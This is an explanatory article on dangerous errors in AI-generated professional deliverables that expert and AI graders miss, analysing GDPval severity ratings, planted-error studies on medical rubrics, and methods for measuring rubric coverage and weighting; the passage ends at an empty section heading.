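# Dangerous errors in AI-produced professional work that expert graders miss

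## What is a latent safety defect, and how do experts grade AI work?

AI systems now produce finished pieces of professional work, called *deliverables*, such as clinical notes, computer programs, circuit schematics, structural designs and tax advice. To find out how good these deliverables are, developers and researchers hire *expert graders*, people from the relevant profession who score them. Sometimes a model, called an *AI grader*, does the scoring instead. A *reviewer* checks a deliverable before anyone uses it, as a senior engineer checks a junior's drawing.

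A *latent safety defect* is an error in a deliverable that could cause serious harm in use and that readers wouldn't notice on an ordinary reading. The rest of the work may be accurate and well presented, so a deliverable can earn a high grade and still injure someone or expose a computer system to attack. Most studies measuring how often professionals catch such errors come from medicine and software. Other fields have little direct evidence, so conclusions about them have to rely on studies of related tasks.

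### Severity, likelihood and visibility

The definition distinguishes an error's severity, likelihood and visibility. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the work were used with the error in it. Likelihood is how probable that harm is once the work is in use. Visibility is how easily a competent reader notices the error. A report with its pages in the wrong order has an obvious but harmless error. A latent safety defect has high severity and low visibility, whatever its likelihood.

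Here are two made-up examples of familiar types of defect. A discharge plan for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis lists 15 mg of methotrexate once a day. The drug and the amount are right, but patients take that dose once a *week*, and taking it daily can kill. Harm is likely because the patient need only follow the plan. In the second example, a schematic for a mains-powered appliance puts the fuse in the neutral wire instead of the live one. The appliance works, and the fuse blows on an overload as it should, but the parts inside stay at mains voltage, and someone who opens the case to find the fault may get a fatal shock. Harm is less likely here because it takes an unlucky sequence of events, and the appliance could run for years without one.

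A classic software example is a login page that builds its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. It passes every test with ordinary names and passwords, but an attacker who types a fragment of query language can read the whole database. A structural example is a drawing of a concrete balcony that looks much like a correct one and shows the right amount of reinforcing steel, but places the steel near the bottom of the slab. Because the slab sticks out from a wall, its top stretches when people stand on it. Concrete is weak when stretched, so the steel has to lie near the top.

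How visible an error is depends partly on who is reading. A pharmacist would probably question daily methotrexate, but a grader who is mainly checking that the plan covers every diagnosis, or who has ten minutes left, might miss it. So it makes little sense to call an error "hidden" without saying who it is hidden from and under what working conditions.

Risk analysts use a similar division. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies it to AI tools for lawyers, separating how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often failures occur, for particular tools at single points in time. They don't measure how detectable the failures are, although New York's court rules for AI-assisted filings rely on careful human review to catch them.

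### Errors of commission and omission

All four examples are errors of *commission*, meaning that the work contains something wrong, which a reader with the right knowledge can find by looking at the right line. An error of *omission* is the absence of something necessary, such as a warning, a test or a load case. Williams gives legal examples of both. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, and a lawyer can check it against a database of cases. Failing to find a controlling precedent is an error of omission, and nothing on the page points to it. Williams argues that the only way to discover it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output cannot suffice "even in principle".

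Reading the output alone does not reliably reveal an omission. Experienced readers can catch some omissions because they know what a given type of document normally contains. A pharmacist may well notice that a methotrexate plan has no blood tests, because such plans nearly always include them. But the pharmacist is then comparing the output with a memory of other plans. This works for standard items but fails for details peculiar to the case, such as an allergy on page 40 of the patient's chart, which a reader who doesn't open the chart will miss.

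*DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents from the data company Surge AI, gives a real example from taxation, where the harm is to the client's finances. A client had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, an owner must usually have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that both dates would qualify, but it didn't mention that the client would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a good deal if the sale is delayed. A grader could confirm that both dates qualify and give the answer full marks.

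### Side-by-side comparison and rubric scoring

Evaluators mostly use one of two methods to turn expert judgement into a number. In a *side-by-side comparison*, the grader reads a request and ranks two or more deliverables that answer it, without being told who or what made each. Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The grader does not have to set an absolute standard and can consider qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether a slide deck looks professional.

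Pairwise grading can miss safety defects because it judges deliverables only relative to each other. If both contain a fatal error, one still wins. If the dangerous one is more polished than the safe one, a grader who hasn't noticed the danger will reasonably prefer it, and the average will count that result as an ordinary win.

The other method uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. The grader decides for each criterion whether the deliverable meets it, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points:

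$$S=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the grader judges that the deliverable meets it and 0 otherwise. Points can be negative. For example, a deliverable might lose 10 points for meeting the criterion "recommends an unsafe dose". The denominator includes only the criteria with positive points.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging a model's reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI grader decides which ones the reply meets.

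Suppose the positive criteria for one case add up to 30 points, and a reply meets them all but also recommends an unsafe dose, which carries −10 points. Its score is (30 − 10)/30, or 67%. If the grader overlooks the dose, the same reply scores 100%. The $m_i$ in the formula are the grader's verdicts, so missing such an error raises the score. An error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score, even if the grader sees it.

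A reply whose penalties outweigh its merits scores below zero. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a related test. A model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies, and the scores were "unclipped", meaning that negative values were left as they were. Even so, an average of 63.4% could come from thousands of middling replies or from excellent replies with a few dangerous ones among them. Readers would need to see the distribution of penalties to tell which.

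### Detection rate and false alarms

A grade from either method does not reveal how good the grader is at finding errors. For that one has to compare the grader's verdicts with the truth. In the simplest case, where each deliverable contains at most one error, there are four possibilities:

| | Grader flags an error | Grader flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable contains an error | Caught | Missed |
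| Deliverable is sound | False alarm | Correctly passed |

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the grader catches. A *false alarm* is sound work that the grader flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound deliverables flagged this way. Evaluating a grader requires both rates, because one who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but doesn't separate sound work from faulty work.

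Suppose a grader reviews 200 deliverables, ten of which contain a dangerous error. The grader flags six of those ten and 19 of the 190 sound ones, so the detection rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%. An evaluator who looks only at the flags sees 25 suspect deliverables, 19 of which are sound, and cannot tell that the grader missed four dangerous ones.

The table's cell for missed errors is hard to fill in because somebody must know about errors that the grader did not report. The usual solution is to add known mistakes, called *planted errors*, to the work. Ordinary evaluations of AI work contain no planted errors, so they produce grades but no detection rate.

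### GDPval, a worked case of expert grading

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) evaluates AI work in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The occupations include nurses, pharmacists, mechanical engineers, software developers, concierges and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, a deliverable made by a person, and often some reference files. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of the tasks.

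The researchers had each model produce three deliverables for each of these 220 tasks. Three experts from the occupation compared each one with the human professional's deliverable, making nine comparisons per task for every model. The experts saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote down their reasons. The researchers also trained an AI grader to imitate the experts. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

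Graders took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, while professionals took 404 minutes to do the task. Even with that much time to grade, two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but we can't tell from the agreement figure how much comes from one expert noticing an error that the other missed.

In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types and reported each type as a share of all samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, graders cited missing required content in 5.40% of samples and factual errors in 2.22%. So experts do catch omissions, at least when the request lists what the deliverable must contain and they can check each item. They may not notice when the deliverable omits something the request never mentioned.

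The same figures show that graders rarely gave a factual error as a reason for their choice. The researchers infer that factual errors are "relatively rare across all models", but graders would also have cited few such errors if they often failed to notice them.

### How bad were the failures?

A model's work could lose to a human's in GDPval because of poor formatting or a dangerous error. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts in the occupation to rate how badly GPT-5 had failed on tasks where its deliverable had lost to the human one. The worst rating, "catastrophic", was for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Their examples include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation of fraud, advice that would cause physical harm, and insulting a customer. "Bad" meant unfit for use but not dangerous, and "acceptable but subpar" meant usable but worse than the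 human's version. Raters could also disagree with the original verdict and judge the model's work to be better.

A little under half of the failures were rated acceptable but subpar, the most common rating. About 29% were rated bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic. In the other 23%, the second expert preferred the model's work after all.

The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losses, so quoting it as a share of all its output overstates what the raters found. GPT-5's win rate in the paper was 39.0%, so at most 61% of its deliverables lost. Three per cent of 61% is about 1.8% of all deliverables, or roughly one in 55, and the share is slightly lower if some of the 61% were ties. With three samples for each of 220 tasks, 1.8% is about a dozen deliverables, which is not many to base a rate on.

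The 1.8% figure is best read as a lower bound on how often GPT-5's work contained a catastrophic error, because raters could rate only what they noticed. A rater who misses the word "daily" in the methotrexate plan will rate it "acceptable but subpar".

Selection is also a problem, and seems at least as serious. The severity raters saw only the losing deliverables. But an error that the first grader did not notice cannot have influenced the ranking, so such errors should be expected among the winners too. The follow-up study thus left out roughly two fifths of the output, and any dangerous error in that portion was, almost by definition, one that an expert had already missed or considered outweighed by the work's merits.

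The 1.8% could also overstate the rate of latent safety defects. Experts who disagree on 29% of comparisons will presumably disagree about severity too, and a few of the dozen may be false alarms. Not every catastrophic failure was a latent safety defect, since an insult to a customer is visible and seldom a safety matter. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded dangerous or clearly harmful types of task, and many of the others seem unlikely to hurt anyone, such as writing a procedure for booking guest accommodation at a golf club in Hawaii. A rate for nursing or mechanical engineering alone could be quite different. Correcting the 1.8% for missed errors would require the raters' detection rate, which GDPval did not measure because it had no planted errors.

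Rare errors of this kind can also change whether using AI saves money. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a task costs $361 when a professional does it unaided. If the professional instead tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result for $86, and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not good enough, the average cost is about $307. That saves about $54 a task, but the researchers note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. One *escaped defect*, an error still present after review, in every thousand tasks would cancel the saving if it cost $54,000, which is a modest sum for an error in medicine or construction.

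### GDPval scores since 2025

The scores above are out of date. In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables beat or tied with the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the leading model on the same measure in a 2026 conference poster. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

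More recent results mostly use another scale. The testing company Artificial Analysis adapted OpenAI's tasks into a benchmark called GDPval-AA, which gives each model an Elo rating, a number computed from wins and losses as in chess. These ratings cannot be compared with the percentages. When OpenAI launched its next family of models in July, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave Elo ratings but no wins-or-ties figure, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. On the newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856.

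OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2, 2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval are associated with faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models.

Higher scores also change what a severity study like the one for GPT-5 would measure. GPT-5.5 lost only about 15% of its comparisons, so a follow-up that examined only losses would miss about 85% of its deliverables. If 3% of the losses were again catastrophic, the measured rate would be below 0.5% of all output, about a quarter of GPT-5's. That fall would come entirely from graders preferring the model's work more often, and it would appear even if the preferred deliverables contained as many dangerous errors as before.

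## Why can a rubric give a high score to dangerous work?

A rubric score depends on which criteria the rubric's writers thought to include and how many points they gave each one. A grader can therefore apply a rubric correctly and still give dangerous work a high score. This happens when no criterion covers the dangerous error (a coverage failure), or when one does but is worth too few points to lower the score much (a weighting failure).

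Suppose an AI system draws the schematic for a controller that switches a central-heating pump. The controller plugs into the mains, but its processor runs on a 5-volt circuit. The same circuit connects to a metal socket on the outside of the case, where the householder plugs in a temperature probe. The controller needs *safe separation*, meaning insulation between the mains and low-voltage parts that still protects people after a single fault. This schematic has none, because it joins the low-voltage circuit to the neutral wire of the mains. Neutral is normally close to earth voltage, so a prototype works and anyone who touches the socket feels nothing. But if somebody has swapped live and neutral at the wall outlet, the socket is at full mains voltage.

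Two made-up rubrics for this task, each worth 50 points, might look like this:

| Criterion | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| 5-volt supply strong enough for every part | 14 | 14 |
| Relay with the right rating for the pump | 12 | 12 |
| Probe circuit that covers the temperature range | 12 | 12 |
| Values and part numbers for all components | 7 | 6 |
| Legible, labelled drawing | 5 | 3 |
| Safe separation between mains and low voltage | none | 3 |

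Everything else in the schematic is right. Under rubric A it scores 50 out of 50, the same as a safe version. Under rubric B it scores 47, or 94%, which most people would read as excellent work with a minor flaw. Rubric B also ranks the dangerous schematic above a safe one that scores 44 because it leaves out the part numbers.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names both failures in RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways in which a rubric can go wrong. The researchers developed RIFT over four rounds of expert criticism of 85 real rubrics, stopping when further rubrics produced no new kinds of fault. "Missing criteria" applies when no criterion covers a checkable requirement that the task implies. "Miscalibrated weighting" applies when a deliverable can fail a core requirement and still score implausibly high. The paper's example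 of miscalibrated weighting is a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for review. It gives 5 points for the filename, 5 for reporting a certain measurement, 5 for clear headings and 1 for the correct recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can therefore score 15 out of 16, or 94%.

Some of RIFT's other categories describe criteria that nominally cover a danger but don't ensure that the grader checks for it. An evaluator might try to fix rubric A by adding "the design is safe". RIFT would class that as subjective language because it doesn't specify what the grader should look for. "The design is correct, safe and well laid out" would be non-atomic because it combines several requirements into one judgment, and a grader who likes the layout may award the points without considering the insulation.

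RIFT defines missing criteria relative to the task. A task that calls for a mains-powered controller plainly implies safe separation, so rubric A is missing a criterion by this definition. But a deliverable can also contain dangerous material that nobody asked for, such as a wrong dose in a helpful aside, and a rubric can cover every requirement of the task and still miss it.

### Planting errors in medical answers

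The most direct test of coverage comes from medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of an AI model's answers to medical questions and compared the scores before and after. They used three benchmarks with rubrics: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases from the internet.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. The researchers drew up 13 types of error from the medical literature, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. If two models agreed that a type of error could plausibly fit an answer, a third model added the error without seeing the rubric. A program limited the size of each edit, allowing changes to only about half a dozen words for a dosage error, for example. Another model then checked that the answer contained just one new error, that the error could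 affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. This left 1,921 pairs of original and edited answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench.

In one pair, the question was about a child's ear infection. The original answer suggested pain relief "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen", and the altered one suggested aspirin, which in children can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition.

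To find out whether such errors matter, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist. Each pair went to two reviewers, who judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, including every review of a dosage error, a threshold error (a wrong cut-off, such as the blood pressure at which to start treatment) or under-triage (telling a patient who needs prompt care to wait).

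The two reviewers of each pair of answers agreed 69.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error that give a claim false authority or add to it without contradicting it, such as overconfidence and invented evidence. In one case, the altered answer cited a made-up study for a correct figure. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

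The reviewers saw the altered words highlighted, so their answers show how much the errors matter but not how many of them clinicians would have caught. "Could change management" is also a lower bar than "could cause serious harm", so not all of these errors are latent safety defects.

### How often the score changed

An AI grader scored the two answers in each pair separately, using the benchmark's own rubric. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a measure called *paired AUROC* (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a standard measure of how well a score tells two groups apart). For *N* pairs, of which the original answer scored higher in *W* and the two answers tied in *T*, it is

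$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher than the version with the error. Coin flips would produce a value of 0.5, and so would a rubric that gave both versions the same score in every pair.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
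| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On all three benchmarks, planting an error most often left the score unchanged. This happened about nine times in ten on HealthBench Professional, where the AUROC was close to chance. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra on this test is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates the detection rate. In 11.2% of pairs, the answer with the planted error scored higher, presumably mostly because an AI grader doesn't always give the same verdict on the same criterion. If this noise is equally likely to help either answer, it also explains a similar number of the pairs in which the original scored higher. Subtracting those pairs leaves about 20% of planted errors that really lowered the score on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench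 Professional. These estimates are rough, but they are more useful to an evaluator than an AUROC.

Paired AUROC also ignores the size of the score difference. Rubric B would get full credit for scoring the dangerous schematic 47 and a safe version 50. So these results are evidence about whether the rubrics cover the errors, and the errors that did lower a score may have lowered it by very little.

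GPT-4.1 graded the responses for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 graded those for HealthBench Professional, so the study doesn't measure how often human graders miss such errors. But gaps in the rubric should affect human graders too, because a physician might well notice the aspirin but couldn't deduct points for it without a relevant criterion.

A better grader than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, helps a little but seems unlikely to close the gap. Farrow and colleagues had two other models regrade one set of HealthBench pairs. The AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a tie was the most common result with each grader.

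Detection also depended on the quality of the answers. Planted errors were easiest to detect in the work of OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, with an AUROC of 0.664. Its answers were less than half as long as o3's, and errors in longer answers changed the score less often, but length explained only part of the difference between the models. If the pattern holds, errors will become harder to detect with rubrics as models improve.

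There are two reasons for caution. Nobody checked that o3's original answers were free of errors, so some pairs compare a flawed answer with a slightly more flawed one. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. A model that misunderstands a case may make several connected mistakes, which would give a grader using a rubric more chances to catch one.

### Why wrong doses escaped

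Farrow and colleagues also looked for the cause of the ties. Three models read the criteria physicians wrote for individual HealthBench questions and labelled those that concerned the content of each planted error. In 66% of cases, no criterion did. The table shows this figure alongside the AUROC and the reviewers' verdicts for each type of error.

| Type of error | Reviews calling it management-changing | Paired AUROC, HealthBench | Cases with no relevant criterion |
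|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment error | 94% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage (needless urgency) | 72% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 0.541 | 79% |
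| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Threshold error | 100% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to seek information (6 pairs only) | 56% | 0.335 | 33% |

In every review, dosage and threshold errors were judged capable of changing a patient's management, yet they were among the errors least likely to affect the score. On HealthBench Professional, planted dosage errors raised the score exactly as often as they lowered it.

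A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer must tell the patient to seek urgent care, so the rubric usually has a criterion that covers under-triage. But the physician can't foresee every drug and cut-off an answer might mention, let alone list the correct number for each. To write a criterion for invented evidence or an unsupported second diagnosis, the physician would have to guess what a model might add.

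Readers usually find omissions harder to notice than wrong statements. A rubric partly reverses this because it is largely a list of things that should be on the page, so graders routinely check for the omissions its writers expected. It is much weaker against wrong statements that its writers did not expect. Its advantage on omissions is still modest, with an AUROC of only 0.615.

A relevant criterion didn't guarantee detection either. When the analysts scored criteria one at a time, those relevant to a dosage error had an AUROC of only 0.616. This is partly because the labelling rule counted any criterion about the same drug as relevant. For example, "Recommends ibuprofen for the pain" would qualify, but an answer can meet it while giving ten times the right dose.

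A longer rubric does not solve the problem by itself either. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question and HealthBench about eleven, which probably explains some of the difference between them. Within each benchmark, however, the number of criteria had no measurable relation to AUROC. Extra criteria reduced ties, but the broken ties favoured the altered answer nearly as often as the original. Adding ten criteria about labels and layout to rubric A would likewise make the heating controller's scores vary more, but for reasons unrelated to the mains.

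### Criteria that state a fact

A criterion helps when it contains the fact in question. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 medical research questions from the MedHallu dataset, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. They scored both answers with three kinds of rubric. The first was a fixed list of 12 general demands, such as "the response must be medically accurate". The second had criteria generated for each question but phrased as broad principles. The third averaged about 29 criteria per question, most of which stated particular facts.

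With the small model Qwen3-14B as grader, the AUROC rose from 0.583 under the fixed list to 0.785 under the detailed rubric. With GPT-4.1 it rose only from 0.794 to 0.826 overall, but from 0.641 to 0.792 on the hardest false answers. A general accuracy criterion works tolerably if the grader knows the answer, while a criterion that supplies the fact makes the grader's own knowledge less important.

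When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the detailed rubrics and scored those hardest answers again, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Most of the remaining criteria covered qualities such as tone, structure and completeness, and a confident false answer can meet those criteria as well as a true one.

These conditions were unusually favourable. The model that wrote the detailed rubrics had the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A simple program that checked each answer against the abstract did nearly as well as the rubrics. Someone writing criteria for a new design has no such abstract. For the heating controller, the equivalent fact to state in the rubric would be "no conducting path joins the mains side to the probe socket". A grader can check that by tracing lines on the drawing, but the rubric will include it only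 if its writer has already thought of the danger.

### What rubrics do well

Rubrics work well when their writer *has* thought of the danger, and evaluators have good reasons for using them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. An overall impression has none of these properties, so two people who disagree about it have little to discuss except their impressions.

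Specific criteria make grading more consistent. When Farrow and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models agreed on 87.6% of HealthBench criteria written for a particular question, but on only 70.7% of the generic ones. Explicit criteria can also be inspected before grading, whereas a side-by-side ranking provides no comparable list. Anyone who reads rubric A can see that separation is missing, and the evaluator can then add the criterion and rescore old deliverables.

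However, consistent grading doesn't protect against a gap in the rubric. Ten careful engineers using rubric A would all give the dangerous schematic 50 out of 50, and their agreement would make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that good criteria improve judgement. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses that are hard to judge, many of them because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a short rubric for each pair after seeing only the instruction, and AI graders then picked the better response. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human preference 38.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It agreed 57.8% of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 84.9% with the human one. For six other models, human rubrics also raised agreement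 above that reached with self-written ones, by a similar amount.

The gap between self-written and human rubrics was widest on safety. With self-written rubrics, graders mostly chose correctly in only about 25–30% of the safety pairs, while the best methods exceeded 90% with human rubrics. "Safety" here mainly concerns whether a model should refuse a harmful request, so the result doesn't carry over directly to insulation or drug doses. There were also only about 80 safety pairs. Still, the result suggests that the same grader can go from mostly wrong to mostly right when someone writes down the requirement that matters. It also gives evaluators a reason to be wary of letting a model write safety criteria.

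### Trying to cover the unexpected

If a rubric misses dangerous errors because nobody can list every dangerous fact in advance, it could list types of error instead. Farrow and colleagues wrote a rubric with one criterion for each of their 13 types, each carrying a 7-point penalty, and had GPT-4.1 apply it to the HealthBench answers. Using the matching criterion, GPT-4.1 caught 90.6% of the planted cases of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage, and 61.8% of treatment errors, but only 30.8% of dosage errors, 16.7% of threshold errors, and 2.2% of omissions. An instruction to look for wrong doses evidently doesn't give the grader the information it needs to identify them.

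Most of the criteria raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of the original answers, although "failure to seek information" flagged about 45%. To check the 90.6% result for invented evidence, the researchers replaced the fictional studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 classed 29 of the 30 as fabricated, explaining in one case that "2026 is in the future". It also flagged eight out of ten real studies from before 2024. The 90.6% therefore mostly reflects the grader flagging any citation it didn't recognise. The false alarm rate on the original answers didn't reveal this, presumably because few of them cited a specific study.

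The other remedy was to give the grader access to evidence. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that had tied under the HealthBench rubrics, which had missed the planted errors completely. They left out omissions because a missing statement can't be looked up. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, ran a web search for each, and judged whether the results supported it. The extracted claims included the planted error in 88.7% of cases, and the grader marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall detection rate of about 78%. The rate for dosage errors was about 83%.

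But the same method also flagged 55.3% of the original answers. If five answers in a hundred contained a dangerous error and these rates applied, the method would flag about four of the five and about 53 of the other 95, and a reviewer would have to check every flagged answer to find the four. Some of the flagged originals might contain genuine mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified them. Better sources might also reduce the number of false flags. As tested, though, the method is more useful for choosing which claims an expert should check than for producing a score.

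Evaluators can also find gaps in a rubric by trying it on real attempts at the task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gives the invented example of a request to add a column of totals to a sales spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt enters formulas, while another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both pass every criterion, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as somebody edits a sales figure. Comparing the two attempts reveals this gap, which is hard to notice from the rubric alone.

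One system has a model write a rubric, compares the rubric with attempted solutions, and revises it where the attempts differ in a way that no criterion covers. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, these rubrics still passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the source spreadsheet. They also passed every output that the benchmark's own checker accepted. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions, because the system could also see how a reference solution differed from the source spreadsheet.

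Learning from differences between attempts can leave safety requirements out of a rubric when every attempt fails them or every attempt meets them. If every attempt at the heating controller lacks separation, comparing them won't reveal the problem. Hasanbeig and colleagues found a case like this, in which a revised rubric allowed a mistake that all three of their models had made. If every attempt has proper separation, the criterion for it doesn't help rank them, and an evaluator who wants a shorter rubric may be tempted to delete it. The researchers warn against removing safety requirements for that reason, because a requirement can be essential even when every attempt meets it.

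### Criteria with too few points

Rubric B has the right criterion but gives it 3 points out of 50. Aich and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of weakness, called *failure score retention*. It is the largest share of the points that a deliverable can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others:

$$\text{FSR}=\max_{i\in C}\left(1-\frac{|p_i|}{\sum_k |p_k|}\right)$$

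Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion *i*, *C* is the set of essential criteria, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. The maximum always comes from the essential criterion with the fewest points. In rubric B that is separation, so the result is 1 − 3/50, or 0.94. A high value means that work can fail an essential criterion and lose only a small share of the points.

Deciding which criteria are essential requires a panel of experts, but this study simulated the panel, and no human expert voted. For each task, GPT-5.5 generated five personas, such as an interventional cardiologist and an ambulance service's medical director for a task about emergency heart care. A criterion counted as essential if a majority of the personas voted that it was.

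Aich and colleagues applied the method to 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for GDPval tasks and half for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on the command line. The average failure score retention was 0.950. On average, then, a deliverable could fail a requirement that the panel considered essential and still earn about 95% of the points, close to the 94% in the schematic example.

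The experts in the study seem to have prioritized what matters, since essential criteria together held 83.5% of the points on average. But those points were divided among many criteria, so each criterion carried little weight. A rubric made up of 20 equally weighted essential criteria has a failure score retention of 0.95, even though its weights contain no mistake. The measure therefore depends on a rubric's length as well as its priorities, and a high value alone doesn't show that the writer misjudged what matters.

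The researchers also checked whether rubrics gave more points to the criteria that the panel considered more essential. They ranked each rubric's criteria by points and by the panel's votes, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. They couldn't do this for 12 of the 60 rubrics because the panel had given every criterion the same number of votes. Across the other 48, the average correlation was 0.195. In 10 of those it was negative, meaning that the rubric tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential.

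In these 10 cases, the points set by human professionals conflicted with the votes of a panel of professionals played by a language model. The model may have been wrong in some of them. With only five votes per criterion, a slightly negative correlation can also arise by chance. The result is a good reason for evaluators to have real experts check the weights of their rubrics, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics have their weights backwards.

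Such a check has to examine the point values, because this fault does not show in a rubric's wording. Aich and colleagues took 35 rubrics and moved points from essential criteria to inessential ones without changing the text. In the most extreme version, failure score retention rose from 0.956 to 0.996, so an essential failure lowered the score by less than half a percent. They also computed 17 other measures of rubric quality, nearly all based on the text of the criteria, and 16 of them did not change.

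The formula doesn't cover every way of scoring. Aich and colleagues note that they measured only the size of the weights, not the effect of penalties or of rules that override the total. In the earlier example of a reply that earns all 30 positive points but loses 10 for an unsafe dose, the formula gives 1 − 10/40, or 75%, while the HealthBench score is 67%.

Even the right weights may not be enough if graders don't follow them. Zhang and colleagues describe AI graders that recognised a violation of a required item, then traded it off against less important qualities. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The grader noted that a response didn't provide it, but chose that response anyway because its explanation was better.

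An evaluator could give separation more points, but the criterion would have to be worth at least 21 of the 50 to push the dangerous schematic below a pass mark of 60%. A 50-point rubric has room for only two criteria of that size, and a mains-powered controller can also kill through a missing fuse, an unearthed metal case or a relay that overheats. Some evaluators therefore add veto criteria, which fail the whole deliverable whatever else it scores.

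## How many errors do clinicians catch in AI-written medical documents?

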